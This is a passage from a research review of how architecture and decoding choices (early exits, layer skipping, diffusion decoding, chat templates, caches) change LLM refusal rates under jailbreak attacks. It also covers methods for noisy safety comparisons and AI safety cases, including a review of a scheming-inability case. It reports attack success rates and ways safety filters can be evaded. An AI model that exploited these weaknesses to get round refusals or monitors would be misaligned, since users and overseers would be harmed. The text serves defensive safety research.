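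$$\tilde H_k = g_k(H_k; \Theta_k)$$

Only the module's weights $\Theta_k$ change in training, which teaches each exit to match the full model's predictions on ordinary text. The researchers then ran the same automated attack against every exit, with 50 harmful requests from each of two collections. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, with two tests of general ability:

| Measure | Layer 15 | Layer 18 | Layer 21 | Full model |
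|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, HarmBench | 4% | 12% | 12% | 28% |
| Attack success, AdvBench | 2% | 0% | 12% | 28% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 31.0% | 61.4% | 62.6% | 62.1% |
| Everyday reasoning (HellaSwag) | 51.9% | 58.1% | 63.5% | 79.2% |

In Llama 2 7B, depth made much less difference. The rates were 36% and 46% at layer 15, and 44% and 54% for the full model.

All exits share the same frozen layers, so differences in pretraining or damage to the original weights can't explain the differences between exits of one model. But each exit has its own newly trained module, and the earlier exits are less capable. At layer 15, Llama 3 answers the four-choice MMLU questions only slightly better than chance, so it may be too weak to give harmful help. Lower ability is not the whole explanation, since Llama 2's earliest exit is also weaker than its full model but hardly more resistant.

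It is also unclear how much the models had been trained to refuse. Najmuldeen and Mousavi call them safety-aligned but describe them as pretrained Llama models and don't name the chat versions. If they used base models, the results provide little evidence about safety training. They describe their findings as associations from a single attack.

Skipping layers in the middle of a chat model can instead make harmful answers more common. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) examined designs in which a router decides which layers each token passes through. On WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers 8.33% of the time. The rate was 41.67% with FlexiDepth, which can skip any of the last 16 layers, and 31.25% with DiffSkip, which skips feed-forward networks. These models keep their last layers available and remain more capable than a model that exits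 very early, so they can still give harmful help when refusal fails.

Which layers ran mattered more than how many. Restoring one skipped layer made answers safer in some cases and more harmful in others. Restoring layers while the model read the prompt helped more consistently than restoring them while it wrote the answer. This fits the evidence that refusal depends heavily on the template tokens at the end of the prompt. Even when earlier layers detected harmful intent, running or skipping a later layer could still lead to a harmful answer.

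Li and Harris therefore trained a router for safety as well as speed. When a route leads to a harmful answer, their method changes the route, has the model write the whole answer again and checks whether it is now safe. The router learns from the changes that work, while the original model stays frozen. Small adapters stand in for skipped layers:

$$h_{\ell+1} = \begin{cases} F_\ell(h_\ell) & \text{if the layer runs} \\ A_\ell(h_\ell) & \text{if the token skips it} \end{cases}$$

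$F_\ell$ is the original layer and $A_\ell$ is the adapter. Compared with FlexiDepth, SafeDepth reduced harmful answers to one set of disguised requests from 55.44% to 25.25%. It also refused fewer of the harmless but alarming-sounding questions in XSTest (4% instead of 12%) and needed 24.5% less computation on WildJailbreak. Its rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak was still 30.21%, more than three times that of the full model, even though the router had trained on other requests from the same collection.

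### When the first token is not written first

In the models discussed so far, the first word of a reply is also the first one the model writes. Diffusion language models separate the two. They start with a reply made entirely of masks, which are placeholders for missing tokens. At each denoising step $t$, the model predicts a token for every position $i$, but commits only some of them:

$$x^i_{t-1} = \begin{cases} \arg\max_v\, p_\theta(v \mid x_t, t) & \text{if the decoder commits position } i \\ x^i_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

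The steps count down, so step $t-1$ comes after step $t$. TheSt term $p_\theta(v \mid x_t, t)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $i$. In a reply to the Python question, the model might generate the word "process" in the middle before it generates the opening words. Shallow alignment, the concentration of refusal training on the first few tokens, could therefore refer to the first tokens in the text or the first tokens generated.

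*Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured when and where refusal words appear in the replies of two diffusion models, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B. The models most often predicted "sorry" and "can't" within the first 8% of denoising steps and the first 2% to 8% of positions, so early steps and early positions largely coincide in ordinary refusals. To separate the two, the researchers fixed short pieces of text at various positions before denoising began. Refusal text made the base models safer at every position tested, and text that signalled compliance made the chat models less safe. Both effects were strongest near the start of the reply. Safety therefore depends on when a token is fixed as well as on its position, an effect the researchers call shallow-step alignment.

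They also examined why the chat models sometimes gave harmful answers. They tracked the first 16 positions and counted a refusal signal whenever the most likely candidate at any of them was a word associated with refusal.

| Model and answer | Signal appeared | Model committed the word | Average duration of signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, safe | 100% | 98.0% | 21.3 steps |
| LLaDA, unsafe | 98% | 4.1% | 7.4 steps |
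| Dream, safe | 100% | 100% | 18.8 steps |
| Dream, unsafe | 96% | 2.0% | 4.9 steps |

Wang and colleagues conclude that unsafe answers usually begin with some tendency to refuse, which fades before the model commits to refusing. The second column may overstate how often this happens, because their word lists include "but", "information" and "provide", which also occur in helpful answers. They filtered the lists using only programming tasks, where such words are rare. The result in the third column is partly true by definition, because a reply that commits to a refusal word is usually a refusal. The difference in duration is better evidence for their explanation.

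Their remedy, Refusal-Aware Early Commitment, changes only the decoding. It adds up the probabilities of refusal words, $m_{\text{ref}}$, and of words such as "sure", $m_{\text{cmp}}$, at each of the first eight positions during the first eight steps. If

$$m_{\text{ref}} \ge \tau \quad \text{and} \quad m_{\text{ref}} \ge m_{\text{cmp}} + \delta$$

for three steps in a row, and a refusal word is among the ten likeliest candidates, the decoder commits that word immediately. The threshold $\tau$ comes from harmless prompts, and $\delta$ is a small margin.

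On HarmBench, this reduced LLaDA's attack success rate from 28.75% to 23.25% and Dream's from 10% to 5.25%. Against an attack designed for diffusion models, LLaDA's rate fell from 40.5% to 34% and Dream's from 26.5% to 12.75%. Accuracy on school mathematics and news classification fell by at most half a point, but those tasks contain few alarming words, and the researchers did not measure how often the method refuses harmless questions like the Python one. The method also can't help when the model produces no lasting refusal signal. *A2D* (2025) proposes changing the training instead, so that a diffusion model learns to refuse at any step, whatever order it writes in.

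## How to isolate the effect of one design choice

If a chat model that limits most of its layers to an attention window answers more harmful requests than another company's model that uses full attention everywhere, the cause could be the window or another difference between the models. They also differ in pretraining data, safety training and size, and training either design again would produce a somewhat different model. Altıntaş and colleagues trained their own models to compare tokenizers because released models differ in too many of these ways.

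Changing the safety data alone can make a large difference to robustness. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) replaced the safety examples for three base models, about an eighth of the supervised training data, with the same number from other public collections. They kept the architecture, the pretraining and all the other examples the same. The share of disguised harmful requests that the models answered fell from 49% to 25% by the judge's count.

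### How much a second pretraining run changes

The main experiment measured how much models differ when nobody changes the design. It used DataDecide, a collection of base models from the Allen Institute for AI built from different data recipes, each a source of text with rules for filtering and mixing it. For each of 25 recipes, Chang and colleagues took three models with a billion weights, each pretrained on 100 billion tokens with a different random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They then trained each base model in two separate runs, using the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO but a different order of examples. This produced 150 chat models with the same architecture and safety examples.

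Each model wrote 20 replies to each of 3,212 disguised harmful requests. For every request, the researchers calculated the share of replies that were not refusals, then correlated these shares between pairs of models. Twenty replies give only a rough estimate, which would lower the correlation $r$ even between identical models, so they corrected it:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

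Here $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ measure how consistent each model's results are between two halves of its own replies.

| What the two models share | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The data recipe, but not the run | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Switching to a different run lowered the correlation by 0.173, more than five times the further drop from also changing the recipe. The switch between runs had the larger effect in all 25 recipes. Models with 150 million and 300 million weights also agreed much less across runs than within a single run.

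The same one of 91 disguises was the most effective against both models in 67% of pairs from one run, but in only 27% of pairs from two runs of the same recipe. The runs still had a lot in common. On the 10% of requests that one model answered most often, a model from another run of the same recipe answered only about 7% less often.

Reusing a pretraining seed barely reduces the variation between runs. Chang and colleagues pretrained one base model twice more with the same starting weights and data order. Chat models from these three runs correlated at 0.844 on average, compared with 0.814 when the pretraining seeds differed and 0.985 when the chat models shared a pretraining run. GPUs don't perform every calculation in the same order each time, and the weights of runs with the same seed already differed after the first training step. Researchers who give two architectures the same seed therefore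 still need several runs of each.

The data recipe had more influence on how often a model answered than on which requests it answered. Chang and colleagues split the variance in the models' average rates into three parts:

| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12–70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16–59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11–37% |

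Even here, a comparison of two recipes based on one model each gave the opposite order to the six-model averages 23% of the time.

### The noise in a comparison of two architectures

These shares give a rough idea of how noisy an architecture comparison would be. Let the standard deviation of the answer rate across all the models be 1, so that the run contributes a variance of 0.32 and the post-training seed 0.19. If both architectures use the same recipe, its share drops out. With $R$ runs per architecture and $S$ post-training seeds per run, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of

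$$\sqrt{2\left(\frac{0.32}{R} + \frac{0.19}{RS}\right)}$$

| Runs per architecture | Seeds per run | Noise in the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.53 |

With only one model per architecture, chance alone typically produces a difference about as large as the standard deviation across models trained with 25 different recipes. Extra post-training seeds take little compute, but they improve precision less than extra pretraining runs do. Two pretraining runs with one post-training seed each give a more precise result than one run with four seeds.

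In Chang and colleagues' data, one unit is about 4.9 percentage points, so three runs with two seeds each leave noise of roughly 2.5 points. Estimating that noise from only six runs raises the smallest difference that is significant at the usual 5% level to 2.78 times the noise, or about 7 points. Many of the architectural effects people want to measure could easily be smaller.

These numbers are uncertain. If the recipe's true share were at either end of its interval, the noise with one model per architecture would be 0.77 or 1.33. With three runs and two seeds, it would be 0.40 or 0.69, provided the rest of the variance splits in the same proportion. The shares also depend on the judge. When Chang and colleagues used a second judge, Qwen3Guard, the recipe's share fell to 23% and the run's rose to 49%.

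The calculation also assumes that the shares apply to other architectures. Chang and colleagues measured them on small dense models with one post-training method. Mixture-of-experts models might vary more between runs, because small differences in the weights can change which experts process a token, but no study found so far has measured this.

### Three kinds of experiment

Researchers can test many design choices without pretraining new models. The table uses the same units for noise and gives compute time in hours on one H200, a high-end graphics processor, based on Chang and colleagues' records for models with a billion weights.

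| Experiment | Noise, one model per version | Hours per additional model |
|---|---|---|
| Change one thing in a finished model | 0.04 | 2 |
| Post-train one base model in different ways | 0.62 | 32 |
| Pretrain matched models | 1.01 | about 780 |

Researchers can change a finished model's tokenization, template, cache or available experts without changing its weights. This removes training noise from the comparison, and each request serves as its own control. Most of the experiments on earlier design choices work this way. They show how a change affects a model trained without it, but not how a model trained with the change from the start would behave. For example, retokenized text weakens refusal in OLMo-2-7B, but a model pretrained on text split that way might refuse just as well. A result may also be specific to one training run, so it is worth repeating the experiment on several models.

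The second kind of experiment suits choices that developers make in post-training, such as the chat template and role tags. Researchers train copies of one base model on the same examples in different formats. Because the copies share a pretraining run, only the post-training seed adds noise, and four seeds per format would reduce that noise from 0.62 to 0.31. However, one format might happen to suit that base model. Repeating the comparison on at least three base models would show whether the effect is consistent. Pretraining text may also contain conversations in one of the formats, which would give that format an advantage.

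Researchers can also add some architectural changes to an existing base model, as Zverev and colleagues did with ASIDE's rotation. The measured effect then includes any harm done by converting the model. ASIDE's poor results on GPT-OSS-20B, which had already been post-trained, may be partly due to this harm.

To see how a tokenizer, attention window or number of experts affects a model over the whole of training, researchers have to pretrain matched versions that differ in that choice. To measure refusal, a comparison like the one by Altıntaş and colleagues would also need safety training and several runs of each version. If researchers can't match two things at once, such as the number of tokens and the amount of text, they can run the comparison twice, matching a different one each time.

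Even a well-matched experiment measures a design choice's effect under only one set of safety data. When Chang and colleagues changed the safety examples but kept the pretraining run, the correlation between the old and new models was 0.558, lower than between models from two pretraining runs with the same safety data. Most of the shortfall was on requests from WildJailbreak, whose training examples were among those removed. They therefore limit their conclusion about pretraining runs to models with the same post-training.

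### Testing choices together

Design choices can interact, as the student's and teacher's templates did in distillation. Researchers who start from a baseline and change one choice at a time miss these interactions because they never test changes together. A factorial design tests every combination and uses every model to estimate each effect.

Suppose researchers want to know how two tokenizers and two chat templates affect refusal. They do three pretraining runs with each tokenizer and post-train each base model once with each template, which gives twelve chat models. Given the shares above, the noise would be 0.53 for the tokenizer's effect, 0.25 for the template's effect, and 0.50 for the interaction, which is the difference between the template's effect under one tokenizer and under the other. The template's effect is the most precise because the researchers measure it within each pretraining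 run. If the twelve models had varied only in tokenizer, the noise in the tokenizer's effect would still have been 0.53, so studying the template as well requires no extra models.

This assumes that a template's effect varies between runs only because of randomness in post-training, which is optimistic. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Five choices with two options each give 32 combinations, although a well-chosen 16 are enough to estimate each effect and each pairwise interaction if more complicated interactions are negligible.

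### Sampling replies more than once

A single reply doesn't reliably show how a model handles a request. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) scored ten replies to each disguised request on a scale from 0 to 1. For nearly one in five requests, the scores spanned the entire scale.

Models' responses to plain harmful requests also vary with temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, and with the random seed. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 such requests to four chat models with 7 to 12 billion weights, using four temperatures and five seeds. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got responses with different labels across these 20 settings. Responses to requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable.

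For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single reply matched the majority label of five replies 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Using three replies raised agreement at temperature 1 to 94.8%. These percentages are somewhat inflated because the majority includes the replies being checked. Replies can differ even at temperature 0, where all five were identical for 73.4% of requests with Llama but only 17.6% with Qwen2.5 7B.

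Most of this variation cancels out in an average over many requests. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, sampling contributed a standard deviation of only 0.15 points to the average rates, compared with 2.7 points for the pretraining run. But that experiment used 3,212 requests with 20 replies to each. Its figures imply that 200 similar requests with one reply each would have a sampling error of about 2.5 points, nearly as large as the variation between runs. Once a test has enough requests and replies, adding more won't improve an architecture comparison much, and the remaining budget is better spent on additional runs.

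### Checking the judge in every condition

If a judge makes the same errors on both versions of a model, much of the error cancels out in the comparison. But a judge that errs more often on one version can make the two appear to differ when they don't.

Chang and colleagues checked WildGuard, their main judge, against their own labels for about 400 replies. WildGuard found 97.7% of the replies they counted as answers, but it labelled many refusals as answers too, so only 52.8% of its "answer" labels were correct. After correction for these errors, the models' average answer rate fell from 52.8% to 27.8%.

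Suppose two architectures both have a true rate of 28% and the judge misses no answers. If 50% of its "answer" labels are correct for one architecture and 60% for the other, the measured rates will be 56% and 47%. This false 9-point difference is larger than the 7-point difference that looked convincing above.

Such differences between models are realistic. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, and found that accuracy depended heavily on the model and the type of attack, with many judges close to random guessing. It concludes that a judge's good score on ordinary replies may not carry over to adversarial tests. A judge's consistency can also vary. Larsen looked at requests to which a model had given five identical replies, and found that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled some copies differently for 9 of 154 requests to Qwen2.5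 but only 1 of 643 to Llama.

People should therefore label a sample from every condition without knowing which model wrote each reply. By labeling 200 replies that the judge called answers, they can estimate the share the judge labeled correctly to within about 7 percentage points. They also need a written rule for borderline replies. Chang and colleagues' two annotators disagreed 152 times about whether a reply was a refusal or a harmless answer, and the same annotator chose refusal in 145 of those cases. In Larsen's tests, the share of requests with inconsistent labels was 24.9% when partial answers had their own category, 17.8% when they counted as harmful, and 11.4% when they counted as refusals.

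Using a list of phrases to identify refusals is especially risky here, because a design choice may change only how a model words its refusals. In Qwen2.5-3B, for example, compressing the cache mostly changed the wording.

### Harmless requests and unfamiliar input

A model that refuses everything or writes nonsense will have a low attack success rate, so every comparison also needs a test of ordinary ability and a set of harmless requests, including alarming-sounding ones like the Python question. Measuring how often models answer harmless requests may take more runs than measuring how often they answer harmful ones. In Chang and colleagues' models, the pretraining run accounted for 72% of the variance in how often models answered harmless requests. To estimate a recipe's average rate with a standard error of 2 points, they would have needed six runs for harmless requests and three for disguised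 harmful ones.

Harmless requests can't fully separate lost safety from unfamiliar input, because refusal may be the first thing to suffer from any unfamiliar format. For a clearer test, researchers can train one version of the model with format A and another with format B, then test both versions in both formats. Let $a_{ij}$ be the attack success rate of the version trained with format $i$ and tested with format $j$. The effect of using B instead of A, when each is familiar, is

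$$a_{BB} - a_{AA}$$

and the average effect of an unfamiliar format is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a_{AB} + a_{BA}) - (a_{AA} + a_{BB})\big]$$

Suppose the rates are 5% for format A and 6% for format B when the format is familiar from training, and 25% and 22% when it isn't. When both formats are familiar, B's rate is only 1 point higher than A's, while unfamiliarity adds an average of 18 points. If we had trained only with A and then tested with both formats, we would have wrongly attributed a 17-point rise to B.

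Keeping the content identical is just as important, so Ye and colleagues trained their role probes on the same text under different tags.

### A protocol for one choice

The attention window is a good candidate for a complete test, which could measure whether a window makes a model more likely to ignore a safety prompt at the start of a long conversation. A window adds no weights, so a model trained with or without one can run either way.

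1. Pretrain three models with full attention and three with a window of 512 tokens in three of every four layers. Use a billion weights, the same data and tokenizer, and a maximum text length of 2,048 tokens for all six.
2. Post-train each base model twice on the same examples and with the same template, changing only the order of the examples. This gives twelve chat models.
3. Begin every test conversation with a safety prompt that also contains an ordinary instruction, such as a limit of fifty words. Add either 100 or 1,200 tokens of harmless conversation, then one of 500 harmful or 500 harmless requests. Collect ten replies to each and stop them at 200 tokens, so that the short conversations fit entirely inside the window.
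4. Score the replies with two judges. Have two people label at least 200 replies for each combination of attention design and conversation length, without knowing which is which.
5. For each run, calculate how much the rate of harmful answers rises from short to long conversations. Compare the three values for full attention with the three for the window. Thousands of replies from one run still count as one run.
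6. Repeat the tests with the window switched on in the models trained without it, and off in the models trained with it.

Subtracting the rate in short conversations removes whatever makes a run more or less compliant at both lengths, so this test may detect effects smaller than 7 points. If the test shows no difference, the researchers should report how large an effect the data can rule out.

They should also decide in advance how to interpret the possible results:

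| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Models with a window give more harmful answers in long conversations and also exceed the word limit | They lose access to early text in general |
| They give more harmful answers in long conversations but keep to the word limit | The window weakens the safety prompt in particular |
| They give more harmful answers at both lengths | Training with a window affected refusal generally, or the runs differ by chance |
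| Harmful answers increase only when the window is switched on or off after training | The model is running in an unfamiliar way |

Publishing these rules before the experiment makes it harder to explain away an unexpected result. Chang and colleagues predicted that the data recipe would affect which requests break a model at least as much as the pretraining run would, but they found that the pretraining run had the larger effect.

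The six pretraining runs would take about 4,500 hours on one H200, and post-training and testing about 400 more, roughly what Chang and colleagues used for their 150 models, whose pretraining was already done. Larger models would take far longer. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which each pretraining run of a seven-billion-weight model took about 15,000 hours on the older A100 processor, so six runs would take about 90,000.

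## Whether design choices belong in safety cases

Developers have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, even though nobody has isolated the effects of most design choices on refusal. Some now justify their decision with a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. If a new template or cache policy can weaken refusal, the safety case may need to cover these choices as well as test scores.

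### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model refuses requests for help with fraud". Evidence, such as test results, establishes trustworthy facts. An argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. If a model refused 500 out of 500 test requests, this supports the claim only if the requests resemble those of real users and the model behaves in deployment as it did in the test. A safety case splits large claims into smaller ones, forming a tree with evidence at its leaves.

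*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adds two more parts, warrants and defeaters, in a worked case for a coding agent. Warrants state what a step in the argument depends on, and defeaters record what could undo a claim. Many design choices fit naturally among the warrants. For example, the step from test results to safety in deployment depends on the deployed model using the same chat template as the tests.

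*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Safety cases later spread to aviation, cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. In these fields, engineers start a safety case when development begins and keep revising it until they retire the system.

AI developers and researchers took up safety cases around 2024, when the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research topic. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how a company will test for and reduce serious risks. At least 12 companies had such frameworks by late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), though a framework is not a safety case.

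*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types of argument. A developer can argue that a model lacks the ability to cause a certain harm, that it has the ability but controls prevent the harm, or that it has the ability but can be trusted not to use it. Refusal matters only for the last two arguments, because a model that can't help with fraud doesn't need to refuse.

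### Testing a finished model or justifying its design

Feakins and colleagues criticise how AI researchers have adapted safety cases. Most AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of deployment, and a model counts as safe because its developer tested it and found no serious problem. Aircraft engineers also test engines, for instance against bird strikes, but these tests are one step in a longer argument that rests mainly on decisions they made throughout the engine's design.

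Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to make the same kind of argument. Developers might change the pretraining data to remove a dangerous ability, and managers might consider the risks of a novel architecture before anyone builds it. For example, a model that reasons in a form people can't read may perform better but is harder to oversee. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* directly proposes weighing architecture in a safety argument, although its worked example concerns deceptive models and weapons-related abilities rather than refusal.

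The comparison with aircraft is limited because engineers can often calculate from a design how a part will behave, whereas developers discover many of a language model's abilities after training it. Lee and colleagues see AI safety cases moving from justifying a design towards justifying observed behaviour. Their proposed templates still include deductive reasoning about architecture and controls, combined with statistical reasoning from tests, and state the context in which each claim holds.

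### Why a test result needs its configuration

A developer tests a model with a particular tokenizer, template, cache policy and way of routing tokens. Changing any of these can make the result a poor guide to how the deployed system will behave. For example, skipping layers made a Llama 3 model much more likely to give harmful answers, and a safety prompt could make a fine-tuned Llama 2 either safer or more dangerous. A reader couldn't see such differences in a safety case that gave only the model's name and score.

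The people who change a system often aren't the people who tested it. Lee and colleagues point out that many companies build applications on models that outside suppliers update, sometimes without notice, so these companies can't freeze the version they tested. With an open model, the weights stay the same, but whoever runs the model can replace its template or compress its cache after the supplier has tested it.

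*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised the safety case's clear structure and open tests, but couldn't tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, long-term memory, guardrails and the software that lets it act as an agent. They also wanted the safety case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

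The Gemini argument was based on a lack of ability, which may depend less on formatting than refusal does. The same omissions would matter more in a safety case based on refusal, because changing a few template tokens can affect whether a model refuses without reducing its abilities.

### Objections and replies

A sceptic can reply that a safety case should rest on measured behaviour. If the deployed system refuses harmful requests in thorough tests, it doesn't matter whether its layers use full or windowed attention. Explanations based on architecture can also be wrong, as the conflicting results on attention heads show. If a setting might change, the developer can test the new one.

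This is a good reason to prefer tests to theories about the design, but developers still need to describe the design. Four templates, three cache settings and two levels of numerical precision already give 24 configurations. A developer who tests six of them has to say which six and explain why the results should apply to any others that customers can use.

Researchers have rarely isolated the effect of a design choice on refusal, and separate pretraining runs of one design can differ substantially. A developer therefore has little basis for claiming that a certain tokenizer or number of experts makes a model safer. This is another objection to including design choices in safety cases, but a developer can suspect that cache compression could affect its own model without knowing the average effect on all models. It can test this directly by running the finished model with and without compression.

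The sceptic might object that almost any change could affect refusal, so developers would never finish testing. Developers do need a way to choose which changes to test first. Barrett and colleagues propose ranking defeaters by how likely they are to hold, how much they would reduce confidence in the main claim, whether they would break its logic, and how much work it would take to resolve them. By these standards, compressing the cache deserves an early test because experiments have linked it to lost instructions, and comparing the model with and without compression takes little work. A server upgrade that produces identical outputs on a fixed set of prompts can wait.

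Filters outside the model raise a different difficulty. Many services check requests or replies with a separate classifier, and the whole system may remain safe even if the model's own refusals weaken. The chance that harmful help reaches the user is then

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{model answers}) \times P(\text{filter misses} \mid \text{model answers})$$

Suppose the model answers 5% of disguised harmful requests and the filter misses 10% of harmful exchanges overall. If the failures are unrelated, harmful help gets through 0.5% of the time. But a disguise that works on the model may also work on the filter. If the filter misses 60% of the exchanges in which the model answers, the rate is 3%. The developer has to measure the filter on the disguised requests that the model answers, and changing the template or tokenizer can change which requests those are.

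The filter also has its own design. It may be another language model with its own tokenizer and template, or it may read the main model's internal states. The probe in *Any-Depth Alignment* reads states at the assistant header, so a new template could weaken both the probe and the refusals it was meant to back up. Still, if tests show that a filter works well by itself, the safety case can rely mainly on the filter and cover the main model's design in much less detail.

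The last objection is that a long list of software versions can make it hard to find the claim that a decision-maker needs to judge. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that become a bureaucratic exercise in confirming what the company already wants to believe. Feakins and colleagues take the term from the official inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. They also report a related criticism by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence about risk.

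More assumptions also make it harder to reach a high level of confidence on paper. Barrett and colleagues calculated confidence for a small part of a case about cyberattacks, using two methods:

$$P_{\text{product}} = \prod_i p_i, \qquad P_{\text{sum of doubts}} = 1 - \sum_i (1-p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the confidence in component $i$. The product method treats the components as independent, and both methods assume every component must hold. With seven components, 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% in each. If the developer added five design assumptions, each of the twelve components would need about 99.6%. If each stayed at 99.3%, confidence in the whole would fall to about 92%.

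However, the claim depended on those five assumptions before anyone wrote them down, so the original 95% was too high. Some of them also reduce confidence very little. An operator can be almost certain that two template files are identical, but much less certain that a new router will preserve refusal. Developers can keep the safety case short by recording the configuration in a separate register and mentioning a design choice in the main argument only if changing it could plausibly change the conclusion.

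### Three roles for a design choice

A design choice can have three roles in a safety case, and the evidence it needs depends on the role. Much of the disagreement comes from treating every mention of a design choice as a claim that it makes the model safer.

| Role | What the developer asserts | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded condition | The tests used this setting, and so does the service | Exact versions and settings, and a check that they match |
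| Trigger for retesting | Changing this setting could alter refusal | A plausible mechanism or an experiment on a finished model, and a test to run after a change |
| Positive evidence | This design makes harmful answers less likely | A proof that it blocks a route to harm, or controlled comparisons |

Recording a condition requires no theory about why a model refuses. The developer notes the weights, tokenizer, full template, system prompt, sampling settings, numerical precision, cache policy, routing settings and filters. The template's name is not enough, because two files with the same name can differ by one token. It is safer to log the final token sequence that reaches the model and compare it with the sequence from the tests. This would also show whether the serving system converts typed markers into real control tokens when the test software did not.

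A developer needs some reason to expect an effect before making a design change a trigger for retesting, but the evidence can be fairly weak because a mistake usually just leads to an unnecessary test. Each trigger also needs a rule for which tests to repeat. After changing the cache policy, the developer might repeat the long-conversation tests. After fine-tuning, it would have to repeat nearly all the tests, since fine-tuning on even harmless examples can weaken refusal. The rule should also state in advance how large a change in the results would stop deployment.

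Positive evidence is much harder to obtain, except when a design blocks a particular attack route completely. For example, if a server encodes untrusted text with every reserved token disabled, no user can insert a real control token. An engineer can check this by reading the code and trying every reserved token, without comparing separately trained models. The result supports only a narrow claim, because ordinary text that imitates control tokens can still influence a model.

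Broader claims need controlled experiments. A developer who adds Shilov and colleagues' attention gates to a new model would still have to test that model for prompt injection, and those tests would provide most of the evidence. Design information adds to test results when it helps predict behaviour on untested inputs. With a byte-level model, for example, testers don't have to sample different tokenizations, though they still have to test misspellings and rare languages.

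Current evidence gives developers good reason to record design choices and use them as triggers for review, but much less reason to cite them as proof of safety.

### A claim tree for refusal

Suppose a company runs an open mixture-of-experts model as a chat assistant on its own servers, with a filter that checks each reply. It wants to argue that the model refuses requests for help with fraud. To make this measurable, the company's main claim is that at most 1% of the model's answers to such requests are harmful. This claim covers the model without the filter, and the company would support a claim about the whole service separately.

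- Claim 1: In the deployed service, the model gives harmful help in response to fewer than 1% of requests for help with fraud.
  - Claim 1.1: In the tested configuration, the model stays below this limit. The evidence is its replies to 1,000 requests, with people checking a sample of the judge's labels.
  - Claim 1.2: The test requests represent those that users send. The evidence is a comparison with real conversations, covering languages, conversation lengths, output formats and common disguises.
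  - Claim 1.3: The service runs the tested configuration. The evidence is a set of checks on each part.

The argument is short. If the tested configuration meets the limit on representative requests and the service runs that configuration, the service should meet the limit too. Claim 1.3 depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | Evidence | Changes that reopen the case |
|---|---|---|
| The weights are the same | Matching file checksums | Any fine-tuning or new model version |
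| Users can send only text, and typed markers stay ordinary text | Every reserved marker sent through the live tokenizer | A new tokenizer, new tool markers, or an interface that accepts token IDs |
| The template and system prompt are the same | Matching token sequences from tests and live conversations | An edited or missing prompt, a new role tag, or a new output format |
| The model keeps its full cache at the same precision | Server settings and a test of long conversations | Eviction, lower precision, or a higher length limit |
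| The router can use every expert | Matching expert choices on a fixed set of prompts | Disabled experts or a different number of experts per token |

A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and the code almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. Small numerical differences between processors can occasionally change which experts the router picks, so the routing check needs a tolerance.

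The company also has to decide how many harmful answers it can accept in the test. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer in $n$ independent requests would be

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\,0.01^i\,0.99^{\,n-i}$$

To support the claim with 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 0.05. The company can accept up to four harmful answers in 1,000 requests, but none in 299. Slight variants of a single request don't count as independent, and the calculation doesn't cover an attacker who keeps searching until something works. A claim about determined attackers would need its own branch and tests.

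Suppose the test produced two harmful answers, and the company later decides to evict part of the cache to save memory. Claim 1.3 no longer holds for the old results. The weights and test requests are unchanged, so the company can rerun the same requests, including those in long conversations, with the new cache policy. If it gets nine harmful answers, the measured rate of 0.9% is still below the limit, but the true rate could be as high as about 1.6%, so the evidence no longer supports the main claim. The company could restore the full cache, protect the system prompt and template tokens from eviction and test again, or collect more data.

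Software can do much of the monitoring. Lee and colleagues describe earlier proposals for dynamic safety cases, which link claims to live measurements. In this example, a program could compare the checksums and settings whenever the company updates its servers, and mark Claim 1.3 as open if anything differs.

Even if every setting matched, the model might misbehave only in a format that nobody thought to test. The company should record this defeater next to Claim 1.2, along with its search for such formats, so that an outside reviewer could judge whether the search was good enough.

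### What developers have to document

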